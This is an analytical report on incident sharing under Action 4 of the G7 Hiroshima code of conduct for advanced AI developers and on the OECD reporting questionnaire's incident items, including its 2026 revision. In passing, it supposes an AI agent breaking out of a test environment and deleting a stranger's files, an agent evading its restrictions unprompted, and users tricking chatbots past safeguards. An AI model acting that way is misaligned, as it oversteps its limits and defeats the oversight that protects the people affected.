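# Incident sharing under the G7 Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI developers

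## The G7 code and what it means to share an AI incident

The Group of Seven (G7) published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima code) on 30 October 2023. The code is a voluntary list of 11 actions for companies and other organizations that build the most capable AI systems. The G7 is a forum where leaders and ministers from Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States meet, together with the European Union. It has no founding treaty, permanent staff or power to make law, and its presidency passes to another member every year. In Action 4 of the code, the G7 calls on developers to share safety information and report incidents, with one another and with governments, civil society and academia.

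### How the Hiroshima process ran

The process is named after the May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, where the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. ChatGPT had been released about six months earlier. The leaders wanted the group to hold its discussions by the end of the year, in cooperation with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich democracies.

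The ministers kept to the timetable, and on 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the code and a companion set of guiding principles, and called on developers to commit to applying the code. They meant it as a stopgap for organisations to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and the governments promised monitoring tools to help organisations "stay accountable". On 1 December the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) included the code in the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, along with the guiding principles, an OECD report on generative AI and a set of joint projects. They also planned a website listing the organisations that commit to the code.

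Italy took up the promise of monitoring when it held the G7 presidency in 2024. In *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, an annex to their Trento declaration of 15 March, the G7 ministers pledged to find tools "for monitoring the application of the Code of Conduct" by organisations that commit to it voluntarily. The annex does not mention a place where a company or government could send an incident report.

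The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it with 20 organisations in 10 countries from 19 July to 6 September 2024. Those dates come from the G7 ministers' October statement (G7, 2024); the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024) gives the start date as 9 July, probably a slip. The participants included large developers, start-ups, research institutes and firms that audit AI. Some worried about who would see their answers and what would happen to sensitive information, according to *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's public tracker of digital regulation.

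The OECD opened the finished questionnaire, known as the OECD reporting framework, on 7 February 2025. It announced the first 19 reports that April in *A milestone in international AI transparency* and had published 25 by the end of the year. On 28 May 2026 it launched version 2.0, which simplified the questions for small and medium-sized firms and sorted them by role, so that companies that train models and companies that only use them can each focus on the relevant questions (OECD, 2026). The G7 ministers, then meeting in Paris, commended the revision.

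### Endorsing, pledging and submitting

An organisation can endorse the Hiroshima code, pledge to report on how it applies the code, or submit a report. "Signatory" is the wrong term for a company that supports the code, because the G7 opened no register for signatures and prescribed no wording.

An organisation endorses the code by publicly stating its support. The G7 had universities, civil society groups and public bodies in mind as well as companies, and by December 2023 its ministers had welcomed some "statements to support" the code. An endorser expresses a general intention to follow the 11 actions in proportion to the risks of its systems. It does not have to submit a document or meet a deadline.

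The closest thing the code has to a list of signatories is the Italian government's *Trento AI Declaration*, which came out of an event on the Hiroshima process and is separate from the ministers' declaration of the same name. It names 16 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and government representatives from Japan, Italy and Canada. The participants committed to promoting the adoption of AI by businesses and the public sector, but on the code they only stressed the importance of further collaboration on how to implement it.

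Membership in the Hiroshima process's two groups is easily confused with reporting to the OECD, which is separate. Japan launched a Friends Group of states in May 2024 and a Partners' Community of companies and other organisations in February 2025. By March 2026 the Friends Group had 66 members and the Partners' Community had 38, according to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026). Members support the "spirit" of the process, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministry announced Anthropic as a new partner in October 2025, six months after Anthropic had filed its first report with the OECD.

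A pledge is a promise to fill in the questionnaire. Thirteen developers had pledged when the OECD (2025) launched the framework, and all of them eventually reported, the last being Amazon at the end of October 2025. In the second round, more than 50 organisations pledged to report under version 2.0. By 30 November 2026 the OECD's page of submissions listed 35 reports since the revision, but fewer than half of the organisations that pledged had submitted one. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI had still not reported, while Anthropic had reported without being on the list of pledges. The OECD's published terms set no penalty for breaking a pledge.

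Submitting a report is the only one of these acts with written conditions. Under the OECD's rules, a submitter must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. It must answer every question and attest that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. It must report again at least every 12 months, and the OECD may ask for additional submissions in between.

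In return, the OECD lists the organisation under the "HAIP brand", a logo meant for organisations that both commit to the code and complete the questionnaire. But the only instruction for joining in the OECD's *HAIP Brand* is to complete the questionnaire, so in practice an organisation commits by filing a report.

The brand offers little assurance. OECD staff check that the submitter is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. It can remove an organisation for failing to update its report, giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with what it reported. The last ground could have some effect, but because staff do not verify the answers, an outsider would normally have to discover the inconsistency.

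Opinions differ on whether such light duties are a fault. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that belongs to the Partners' Community, welcomed the first company reports in June 2025 but urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law. It argued, in a statement reproduced in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, that voluntary commitments do not give the legal clarity that protecting human rights requires. The case for the present design is that more organisations can take part. When the OECD (2026) presented version 2.0, its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, argued that letting many kinds of organisation show their practices would help firms of all sizes adopt AI. A demanding regime would presumably have kept many of the small firms away. Whether their reports help a government that wants to learn about accidents depends on what counts as an incident.

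### AI incidents and AI hazards

The G7 did not define "incident" in the code. The OECD had had an expert group at work on the term since January 2023, and it published the result in May 2024, half a year after the code. Two OECD officials, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of four kinds:

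- injury or other harm to the health of people;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is the same sort of event, but one that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" and has not caused harm. Near misses count as hazards, however alarming. If an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and does no damage, that is a hazard, but it becomes an incident if the agent then deletes a stranger's files.

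The definition of an incident is broad in other ways too. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health, and financial loss as harm to property. "Use" includes deliberate misuse, so fraud with a cloned voice qualifies. A developer can also cause an incident before it releases anything, for instance by infringing copyright when it trains a model. Perset and Aranda separately define a serious AI incident, which covers deaths, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, among other things. But they let each jurisdiction decide what is serious, so two governments could legitimately classify the same event differently.

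The OECD uses these definitions in its public monitor, which it fills from news articles, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines "incident" differently, to include near misses as well as actual harm, and notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. A company that promises to "report incidents" may therefore be committing to a lot or very little, depending on which definition it uses.

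### Practice reports and incident reports

A practice report describes how an organisation handles incidents in general, while an incident report describes one event: what happened, when, to which system and with what harm. A hypothetical developer whose AI medical assistant is used in hospitals can illustrate both.

Its practice report might read: "We log every safety complaint. An on-call team grades each one within 24 hours, and we inform customers and the competent authorities of severe cases."

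A developer's incident report might read: "On 3 March, between 09:10 and 14:40, version 4.1 of our assistant gave drug doses in the wrong unit at a children's hospital in Lyon. Nurses caught most of the errors, but two children needed treatment for an overdose. An update to the unit converter caused the errors, and we withdrew the update that afternoon."

A health ministry in Canada can act on the second text the same day by finding out which of its hospitals run version 4.1. The first text gives the ministry nothing to look for. Practice reports are still useful, because a customer can use them to compare two suppliers and a regulator can see whether a company has any procedure at all. But the invented practice report would read the same whether the company had no incidents that year or forty, even if it had logged all forty and told nobody.

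The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* collects practice reports, which describe an organisation's "practices and policies" on topics that include incident reporting. The vocabulary is unfortunate, because a company can "report on incident reporting" under the framework without reporting an incident. The OECD has drawn up a separate common format for incident reports. It narrowed 88 possible criteria for describing an incident or the AI system involved to 29, seven of which are mandatory.

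### The parts of an incident pool

An incident pool is a store of incident reports that several governments contribute to and can all draw from. It serves much the same purposes as any incident reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists several, including preventing a repeat of past harms, noticing new risks, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurers. A pool also lets governments learn from incidents in other countries, which is useful because developers sell the same model in many countries at once and the first country to notice a fault is seldom the only one exposed to it.

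For the dosing error in Lyon to reach Ottawa through a pool, three conditions would have to be met. First, the French authorities, as contributors, would have to learn of the error from the hospital or the developer and be willing to pass it on. Second, a receiving body, which could be an international secretariat or one government acting for the rest, would need a mandate to take in reports, ask follow-up questions and identify when two countries have reported the same event. Third, the contributors would need a common format. If France filed the case under the name of the hospital's software package and Canada searched by the name of the underlying model, Canada would not find the report.

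By definition every contributing government can draw on the pool, but the members would still need access rules that settle whether to open it to developers, researchers or the public, and whether a government that contributes nothing may read everything. Confidentiality is the hardest part. An incident report can expose a patient, a trade secret or a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed, and a contributor that expects a leak will send a bland summary or nothing at all. Participants in the OECD's pilot were uneasy about confidentiality even though they were describing only their general practices. The OECD publishes the answers to its questionnaire in full and tells submitters to leave out anything confidential. That works for reports on practices but would rule out many incident reports.

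A collection can lack one of these parts and still be useful. A database of newspaper stories has a format and open access, but no government contributes to it. A national authority that receives reports from companies under its own law has contributors and confidentiality, but other governments cannot see the reports.

In October 2023 the G7 governments called on developers to report incidents, but the governments have no shared collection of incidents. In 2024 they had the OECD build a way to monitor the code. By the end of November 2026 that work had produced 60 published reports in which organisations describe their own procedures.

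## What Action 4 of the code asks developers to do

Action 4 of the code consists of a heading and six sentences. In the heading, the G7 calls on developers to "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents", but the word "incidents" does not appear again in the action. The six sentences cover what developers should share, with whom, and what they should protect. The word "appropriate" appears four times in these sentences, and because the G7 appointed nobody to judge what is appropriate, each developer decides for itself.

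### The wording of Action 4

"Work towards" is a weak commitment, because a developer can work towards reporting incidents for years without reporting one, and an outsider would struggle to show that it had failed. In October 2023, the European Commission invited comments on a draft. *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, which Davies wrote for the campaign group Connected by Data, asked the G7 to replace "work towards" with a commitment to share information. It also called for mandatory public disclosure of incidents that happen after a system's release. The G7 made neither change. Most of the sentences under the heading use the firmer "should", but they are still only recommendations because the code is voluntary.

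The G7 does not explain "responsible" either. In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling a product's maker about a weakness and allowing time to fix it before making the weakness public. On that reading, a developer may withhold the exact prompt that defeats a safety filter, which is sensible, but the G7 set no deadline for disclosing it.

The heading of Action 4 puts rival developers first, calling for sharing "among organizations developing advanced AI systems", and then adds industry, governments, civil society and academia with the words "including with". A company that briefs two competitors and a university laboratory, but no government, could reasonably claim to be working towards what the heading describes.

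The G7 names four kinds of information to share and adds that the list is not complete:

- evaluation reports, which give the results of tests of a model's abilities and safeguards;
- information on security and safety risks, such as a flaw through which an attacker could steal a model;
- dangerous capabilities, whether or not the developer intended them (in Action 1 the G7 mentions help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves);
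- attempts by "AI actors" to circumvent safeguards, for example by a customer who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a bomb.

All four concern what could go wrong, and none requires that anyone has been harmed, so they are closer to what the OECD calls hazards than to incidents. The hypothetical dosing error in Lyon fits the list poorly. It is not a test result, nobody tried to get around a safeguard, and giving a dose in the wrong unit is hardly a capability. The developer could describe it as a safety risk, or rely on the word "incidents" in the heading.

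Attempts to circumvent safeguards are the only events on the list, and failed attempts count as much as successful ones. A popular chatbot probably receives thousands of such attempts a day, and the G7 gives no guidance on which are worth sharing. The code refers to attempts by "AI actors", a term G7 ministers had used in September 2023 for developers, deployers and users. It therefore does not obviously cover an AI agent that gets around its restrictions when no person has asked it to. A developer would have to treat that case as an unintended capability or a safety risk.

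Developers should also "establish or join mechanisms". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, is one candidate. The G7 says these mechanisms are for developing and adopting shared standards, tools and best practices, and does not mention exchanging incident reports. A company can therefore follow this recommendation by joining a committee on testing methods. The G7 lets the company choose the committee and decide whether any government should have a seat.

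The next sentence of Action 4 recommends "appropriate and relevant documentation and transparency", in particular for systems that cause significant risks to safety and society. This is the closest Action 4 comes to setting a threshold of seriousness, but the threshold applies to systems rather than events. It does not specify which of a risky model's failures a developer should report.

Developers should also work with other organisations "to share and report relevant information to the public", and share "the aforementioned information with relevant public authorities, as appropriate". For a company with customers in 40 countries, the relevant authority might be the regulator at its headquarters, the regulator where the harm occurred, or a ministry that buys its product. The company may choose one of them or conclude that none is relevant. "Aforementioned" is also ambiguous, because the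 information listed just before it does not include incident reports. Read very literally, the sentence could mean that authorities should receive evaluation reports but not incident reports. Given the heading, the G7 is very unlikely to have intended this, but the wording does not rule it out.

The last of the six sentences, "Such reporting should safeguard intellectual property rights," is the plainest and the only one without "appropriate" or "relevant" in it. The G7 does not tell developers how to weigh this protection against safety. If the dosing error came from a proprietary unit converter, the developer could report the error but withhold the cause, which another company with a similar converter would most need to know. It is also unclear whether the protection covers trade secrets. In Action 6, on security, the G7 lists "intellectual property and trade secrets" as if they were separate,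 but in Action 4 it mentions only intellectual property.

### How Action 2 feeds Action 4

Developers can report only the incidents they notice, and can report them well only if they keep records. Action 2 covers both. Once a system is on the market, developers should monitor it for "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse" and take appropriate action. The G7 also encourages them to consider helping users and other outsiders find and report problems, for instance by paying bounties, and to "maintain appropriate documentation of reported incidents".

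In the Lyon example, the developer would be following Action 2 by logging the hospital's complaint, tracing the fault and withdrawing the update. Its log would then contain nearly everything needed for an incident report under Action 4.

The G7 says developers "should" monitor their systems but only encourages them to keep records. A developer that fixes faults quickly but keeps no records has therefore followed the firmer recommendation, yet has nothing to share a year later. "Reported incidents" also seems to mean incidents that someone else has reported to the developer, so it is less clear whether developers should document those their own engineers discover. The G7 wants a wide range of people to have access to channels for reporting vulnerabilities, but it does not mention a channel for reporting incidents. For example, the parents of a child who received an overdose have an incident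 to report but probably don't know whether a vulnerability caused it.

Action 2 also applies only after deployment, whereas Action 4 covers "the AI lifecycle", which includes training and testing. If a model causes damage during a test before its release, the developer should share information about the risk under Action 4 but has no reason under Action 2 to have kept a record. The G7 asks developers in Action 1 to document their testing measures but does not mention incidents there. The G7 also does not explain whether a model counts as "deployed" if only the company's own staff use it.

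### What the G7 left out

Action 4 lacks seven things that a working reporting system would normally have. The Lyon case shows what the absence of each leaves open.

- A definition of an incident. The developer could count only the two overdoses, or also the errors that nurses caught in time.
- A severity threshold. Two children needed treatment and recovered, and the developer has to decide for itself whether that is serious enough to report.
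- A deadline. A report on the same afternoon and a report the following year are equally consistent with the text.
- A format. The developer could leave out the version number, without which a hospital in Canada cannot tell whether it has the same fault.
- A named recipient. The G7 gives no authority, secretariat or contact point to which a developer should write.
- Confidentiality terms. Apart from the sentence on intellectual property, there is no rule on how a recipient should treat patients' details or a fault that the developer has not yet repaired.
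- A duty on governments to pass reports on. If the developer told the French health ministry everything, the ministry could file the report and tell nobody.

Some governments have since written definitions and deadlines into their own laws, but those laws bind only companies in their jurisdiction. Because no one is required to pass reports on, a government could be sure of seeing only the reports that companies had sent to it, even if every developer behaved perfectly.

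### What the governments promised

In the preamble to the code, the G7 governments promised to review and update the code as necessary. They promised only to "develop proposals" for tools to monitor how organisations carry out the 11 actions, and a government can do that monitoring without receiving incident reports. The preamble also encourages organisations to set up "self-assessment mechanisms", so the G7 expected much of the checking to happen inside the companies.

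According to the preamble, "different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions". The ministers had been more explicit about the guiding principles in September, when they mentioned legal frameworks, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a combination of them. France could therefore require incident reports by law, in its own format, while Canada relied on voluntary reporting, and both would be acting consistently with the code. The G7 did not ask its members to make their systems compatible, so their records would be harder to combine later.

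The work plan that the G7 digital ministers adopted on 1 December 2023 did not include an exchange of incident reports between states. The ministers planned to seek support from more governments, urge companies to commit to the code, develop the monitoring proposals and continue joint projects on problems such as disinformation. On the same day, they issued a version of the guiding principles for everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI, adding a twelfth principle to the original 11. The new principle encourages all of them "to cooperate and share information, as appropriate" to deal with emerging risks and vulnerabilities. This extends the call to share information well beyond developers, but it gives regulators no new task.

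### From the White House pledge to Action 4

Much of Action 4 comes from the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which lists eight voluntary commitments that several AI companies made in July 2023. In the same document, the Biden administration announced that it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. In the second commitment, the companies pledged to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards. They also promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism".

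Action 4 resembles the American list too closely for coincidence. Three of its four kinds of information are on that list, and so are the phrases "work toward" and "establish or join". Inflection, an AI developer that had made the American commitments, confirmed the link in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, writing that the code builds on those commitments and puts them into effect outside the United States.

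The G7 reached the final text in stages. On 7 September the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) listed ten possible principles, including one on working toward responsible information sharing that did not mention incidents. The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, the October draft on which Davies commented, added incidents. The final version, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, added evaluation reports. Its fourth principle ends after the four kinds of information. The rest of Action 4, from the mechanisms to intellectual property, appears only in the code.

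| Element of the clause | July pledge | September list | October draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting of incidents | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation reports | No | No | No | Yes |
| Forum or mechanism | Yes, for standards and news of threats | No | No | Yes, for standards and best practices |
| Reporting to the public | No | No | No | Yes |
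| Protection of intellectual property | No | No | No | Yes |

Incident reporting is the most important addition, since the word "incident" does not appear in the eight American commitments. The clause also adds the public, although the companies had separately pledged to publish reports on their new models. The companies had promised to engage with civil society and academia "as appropriate", and the G7 made both more prominent by moving them into the heading.

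According to the White House document, the forum could help companies share information on advances in capabilities and on "emerging risks and threats", and could set up technical working groups. When the G7 restored the mechanism in the final code, it kept the part about standards and best practices but left out the part about threats. Although the G7 added incidents to the heading, it removed the only passage that suggested using the forum to exchange warnings. The open-ended wording of Action 4 still allows companies to use a mechanism in this way.

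The code also uses different verbs from the American document, which records promises by particular companies and usually uses "commit". In Action 4, governments address any organisation that chooses to follow the code, and they usually use "should". The difference is greater in Action 2. The companies had committed to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who disclose weaknesses, or to include AI in their existing bounty programmes. The G7 copied the list of bounties, contests and prizes almost word for word, but it only encourages developers to "consider" them. The code has a wider scope, however. The American commitments that mention particular models covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others on the market in July 2023, while the G7 addressed developers of "the most advanced AI systems" and set no such cut-off.

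### The case for loose wording, and the case against

The looseness was at least partly deliberate. The Government of Japan, which chaired the negotiations, explained in *The Hiroshima AI Process* (2024) that the wording was somewhat abstract so that parties with different perspectives could agree on it. The European Union was finishing a binding AI law and Canada was drafting one, whereas Japan, Britain and the United States preferred lighter rules for particular sectors. Some of them might have rejected a text that required reports within a fixed number of days.

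The other common defence of the code's vagueness is the pace of the technology. Matsuo Yutaka, a University of Tokyo professor who chaired the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council, called speed "of the essence" and praised the G7 for finishing its framework within seven months. But Matsuo also thought it very important to be as specific as possible, and counted the code's examples of risks among its achievements. Those examples are mostly in Action 1, and Action 4 has much less such detail.

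Some officials also expected firmer rules to follow. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) presents the code as an international complement to the EU's binding rules. Foo (2023) reported for Reuters that Vera Jourova, then a senior member of the Commission, said a code would act as a bridge until regulation was in place. On this view, Action 4's lack of a deadline mattered little because legislators would supply one.

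The code can have practical effects even while its text is vague. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, point out that companies may follow a voluntary code because they expect regulation, that businesses can refer to it in contracts, and that courts may consider it when deciding who is liable for harm. They also found that the code overlaps heavily with G7 members' policies, which makes it easier for a government to build the code into its own rules.

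The same two legal scholars nevertheless conclude that the code's "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility". They want the G7 to add a glossary of agreed terms and define clear formats for sharing incidents, which they say include security breaches, biases and unintended consequences in deployed systems. They argue that with a common format, companies and governments could learn from one another's failures and find ways to prevent them.

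Their criticism weakens their own argument about contracts and courts, at least for Action 4. A hospital that made its supplier promise to follow Action 4 would have little to enforce, since the supplier could always say it was working towards reporting. The hospital would have to write its own definition and deadline into the contract. A judge deciding whether a developer had waited too long to warn others would find no time limit in the code.

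Fast-moving technology explains only some of the gaps. It is a good reason to leave the list of dangerous capabilities open, because nobody in 2023 could have written a complete one. But new models would not make a deadline or a recipient's address obsolete, so the need for agreement among governments better explains those omissions. To name recipients, the governments would have had to decide which of their authorities was responsible, and some had no obvious candidate. Japan itself did not open its AI Safety Institute until February 2024.

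That difficulty was temporary. The G7 called the code a "living document", so it could have added a definition or a list of national contact points later without reopening the 11 actions. Developers have less reason to wait, because Action 4 leaves them free to adopt the OECD's definition, set their own deadlines and send their reports to the government of every country where they sell, though it doesn't require them to do any of this.

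## What the OECD questionnaire asks about incidents

Action 4 leaves so much to each developer that outsiders have to ask developers what they chose. The OECD does this with a questionnaire. The first version, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 items in seven sections, and eight items mention incidents. In all eight, the OECD asks how an organisation behaves, without asking it to report a specific incident, a count or a date.

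### The eight incident items of 2025

The questionnaire's seven sections cover risk identification, risk management, transparency, internal governance, labels for AI-generated content, safety research and the public benefits of AI. The OECD estimated that an organisation would need three to four hours to complete them. Most items are open questions with free-text answers.

In item 1b, the OECD asks what practices an organisation uses to identify and evaluate "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse". These are four different things, and a company could arguably answer the question by describing only how it tests for vulnerabilities.

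Item 1d is about whether the organisation uses incident reports, "including reports shared by other organizations", to identify risks, and a yes or no is enough. Japan's communications ministry explains in its guide for submitters, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), that the item checks whether a company learns from failures elsewhere in the industry as well as its own. An incident pool would serve the same purpose. But a "yes" doesn't show whose reports the company reads or what it changed as a result. A firm could truthfully answer "yes" whether it receives confidential warnings from a rival or only follows newspaper stories about that rival's chatbot.

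Items 1e and 1f each include questions about how people can report problems to the organisation. In 1e, the OECD asks whether a "diverse set of stakeholders" can use the organisation's channels for reporting vulnerabilities and incidents, and whether the organisation rewards people who disclose them responsibly. In 1f, it asks whether the organisation can receive such reports from third parties. The questions overlap, but the ministry reads 1e as covering both staff and outsiders, and 1f as covering outsiders only. It expects answers such as a web form, an email address, a button inside the product or a bounty programme.

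The OECD questionnaire improves on the G7 code by asking about channels for reporting incidents. The code mentions channels for vulnerabilities, in Action 2, but none for incidents. If the developer of the dosing assistant gave a web address in its answer, the parents in Lyon would know where to complain, but their complaint would still go only to the developer.

Item 2h covers how the organisation addresses incidents, vulnerabilities, emerging risks and misuse, including after deployment. The ministry explains that 1b is about finding problems, while 2h is about dealing with them. Its examples of a good answer are access controls, simulated attacks, real-time monitoring and compliance with ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard. These are all standing precautions, so a company can list them even if it has never dealt with an incident.

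In item 4d, the OECD asks whether the organisation documents the steps it takes to address reported incidents and keeps those records internally. The ministry wants the records to be good enough for someone to check later and use to prevent a repeat, so that the response does not depend on one employee. A company that answers 4d well therefore confirms that it holds most of the material for an incident report, but the OECD asks only how the company keeps that material.

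In item 4e, the OECD asks how the organisation shares information with others about vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse. In 4f, the item closest to Action 4, it asks whether the organisation shares information about incidents with relevant stakeholders, "as appropriate", and whether it reports such information publicly. Companies could answer 4f with examples, but the ministry advises them to describe whom they share with, how they share and their criteria for going public, following their existing incident procedure. So a G7 government that helped create the framework treats even 4f as a question about procedure.

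For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 submitters, in most cases the people who had drafted the answers. Many were unsure what the OECD intended by some questions, how much detail to give, and whether to describe particular models or company-wide policies. The last point matters for incidents because a company-wide answer has no natural place for the version number of a faulty model.

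### How the submission rules limit what a report can reveal

The OECD publishes every report in full, so any government can read it, but so can competitors, hackers and lawyers preparing a claim. In its 2025 instructions, the OECD told organisations to leave out confidential or proprietary data, and version 2.0 also excludes personal and "otherwise sensitive information".

In the Lyon case, the ban would cover the children's injuries, the design of the unit converter and surely any unrepaired fault. The developer could perhaps write that an update had caused dosing errors at one customer in March, unless its contract with the hospital made that confidential.

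The OECD does not screen or redact reports before publication, and the submitter accepts responsibility for whatever it discloses, even by accident. A company lawyer who has doubts about a sentence describing an incident therefore has good reason to delete it.

The Japanese telecoms company KDDI had a generative AI model draft its answers from public sources, and people then checked them, a KDDI representative explained in a case study in *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025). This avoided concerns about confidentiality. It is a sensible way to fill in the form, but a report drafted like this will not normally contain an incident that the company has not already made public.

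The OECD's checks do not compensate for this caution, because its staff do not verify the answers. They do check that none is missing, so a company must write something under each incident item. However, "Not yet implemented" counts as a complete answer, and Ema and colleagues advise organisations to write it where they have no practice to describe.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the organisation "may request additional non-public supporting information" from a submitter. It could in principle learn of a real incident this way, for example by asking for the log behind an answer to 4d. But OECD staff do not assess the substance of answers, so they have little reason to ask, and they would usually need to have heard about the incident already. The rules also contain no procedure for passing such material to governments.

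The OECD can also request an additional submission between annual reports, for instance after an accident makes the news. A company that fails to respond in time risks removal from the list of organisations under the HAIP brand. The OECD makes no exception to full publication for these submissions, so the company would presumably have to leave out the same confidential details.

Timing is another limit. If a developer files its annual report on 1 March and has an accident on 3 March, almost a year can pass before its next report is due. Publication may add to the delay. The OECD lists 16 reports for the second quarter of 2026 as published on 2 October, just over three months after the quarter ended.

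A company can be delisted for ignoring a request for an additional submission, being based in an ineligible country, letting its report lapse, giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report. Having an incident, or not disclosing one, is not in itself a ground for delisting. A company could lose its listing if it promised in its report to warn authorities within three days and then did not, but not if it had promised only to warn them "where appropriate". The consistency rule therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely about incidents, when governments would need specifics to learn from the reports.

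The OECD does not seem to enforce the annual deadline strictly either. In late 2026 it still displayed spring 2025 reports from SoftBank, Preferred Networks and AI21, with no newer ones. This is only weak evidence of leniency, because the OECD may have removed these companies from the brand without taking down their old reports. Old reports are worth keeping in any case, because they let readers check whether a company has changed its description of how it handles incidents. Ema and colleagues complained in November 2025 that an updated report replaced the previous version, but the OECD now lists reports from both years for companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI.

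The confidentiality rule explains why the OECD does not ask for details of cases, but not why it doesn't ask for a count, since a company could state how many incidents it logged in a year without identifying a patient or a customer. One obstacle to asking for a count is that neither version of the questionnaire defines "incident", so a company that logs near misses would report far more than one that counts only injuries. The OECD could have fixed this by attaching the definition it published in 2024.

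The companies' fear of rankings is probably harder to overcome. When Ema and colleagues presented a sample ranking of submitters at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some participants objected strongly. Companies would be easy to rank by incident count, and those with the most thorough logs might well rank worst.

### What changed in version 2.0

The second version, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, keeps the seven sections but has 31 numbered questions, many with boxes to tick and a request for details. Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026), who reviewed the first round for the Brookings Institution, found that the framework's flexibility made reports hard to compare. The tick boxes should make comparison easier. The OECD will use reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 in its next analysis.

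Submitters now state whether they train models (model developers), build products on top of models (application developers) or put those products to use (deployers). An organisation can choose more than one role, and icons beside each question show which roles the OECD recommends it for. In the handbook by Ema and colleagues, Microsoft had asked for a form divided by role. The OECD (2026) tested the new version with organisations from seven countries.

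The incident questions changed as follows.

| Subject | 2025 item | Version 2.0 | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding incidents | 1b, open question | 2, boxes | Submitters choose from a list of methods |
| Using incident reports, including other organisations' | 1d, yes or no | 2 (one box) and 2.B, open question | Submitters explain how they use the reports |
| Channels for outsiders | 1e and 1f | 3, 3A and 3B | The OECD asks who has access and for web addresses |
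| Rewards for reporting | 1e | 4 and 4.A | The topic has its own question |
| Responding to incidents | 2h, open question | 13, boxes | Submitters choose from three practices or add their own |
| Internal records | 4d | 23 and 23A | Submitters may describe when they escalate an incident |
| Sharing with others | 4e and 4f | 3, 3A, 3C and 3D | Submitters tick types of recipient and describe what they share |
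| Public reporting of incidents | 4f | 3C, one box | The box is no longer specific to incidents |

The biggest improvement is question 2.B, where the OECD has replaced a yes-or-no question with one about how an organisation uses incident reports after deployment to spot new issues, update its risk assessments and "trigger corrective action". A company that only reads the news would now have to describe how it uses that information. It could give an example of a warning that led it to change a product, but a general description is also a complete answer.

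Question 23A is also better than 4d because it invites submitters to describe the thresholds at which they must report an incident to senior leaders or to "external parties". The G7 set no threshold of seriousness in Action 4, so it would be useful to know a company's own. But the wording is "You may indicate", so a company can leave its threshold out.

For sharing, the OECD lists 12 types of recipient in question 3A, including public authorities, industry groups, researchers and the general public. The submitter marks whether each has access always or only when relevant. The OECD gives its own incident website as an example under standards bodies and similar initiatives. However, the question is about who can access the company's "reporting mechanisms", and question 3 covers both receiving and sharing reports, so a tick beside "public authorities" could mean that the company sends reports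 to a regulator, or only that a regulator can send reports to the company.

The revision weakened the old item 4f the most. In 2025, a company had to address explicitly whether it publicly reported information about incidents. In version 2.0, the OECD asks about "risks, incidents or vulnerabilities" together in question 3, and then asks in 3C how the company shares "relevant information". A company that publishes notices about security flaws but has never disclosed an incident can truthfully tick "Publicly". It can clarify its answer in 3D, where the OECD asks what type of information it shares, but only if it chooses to distinguish incidents from risks and vulnerabilities.

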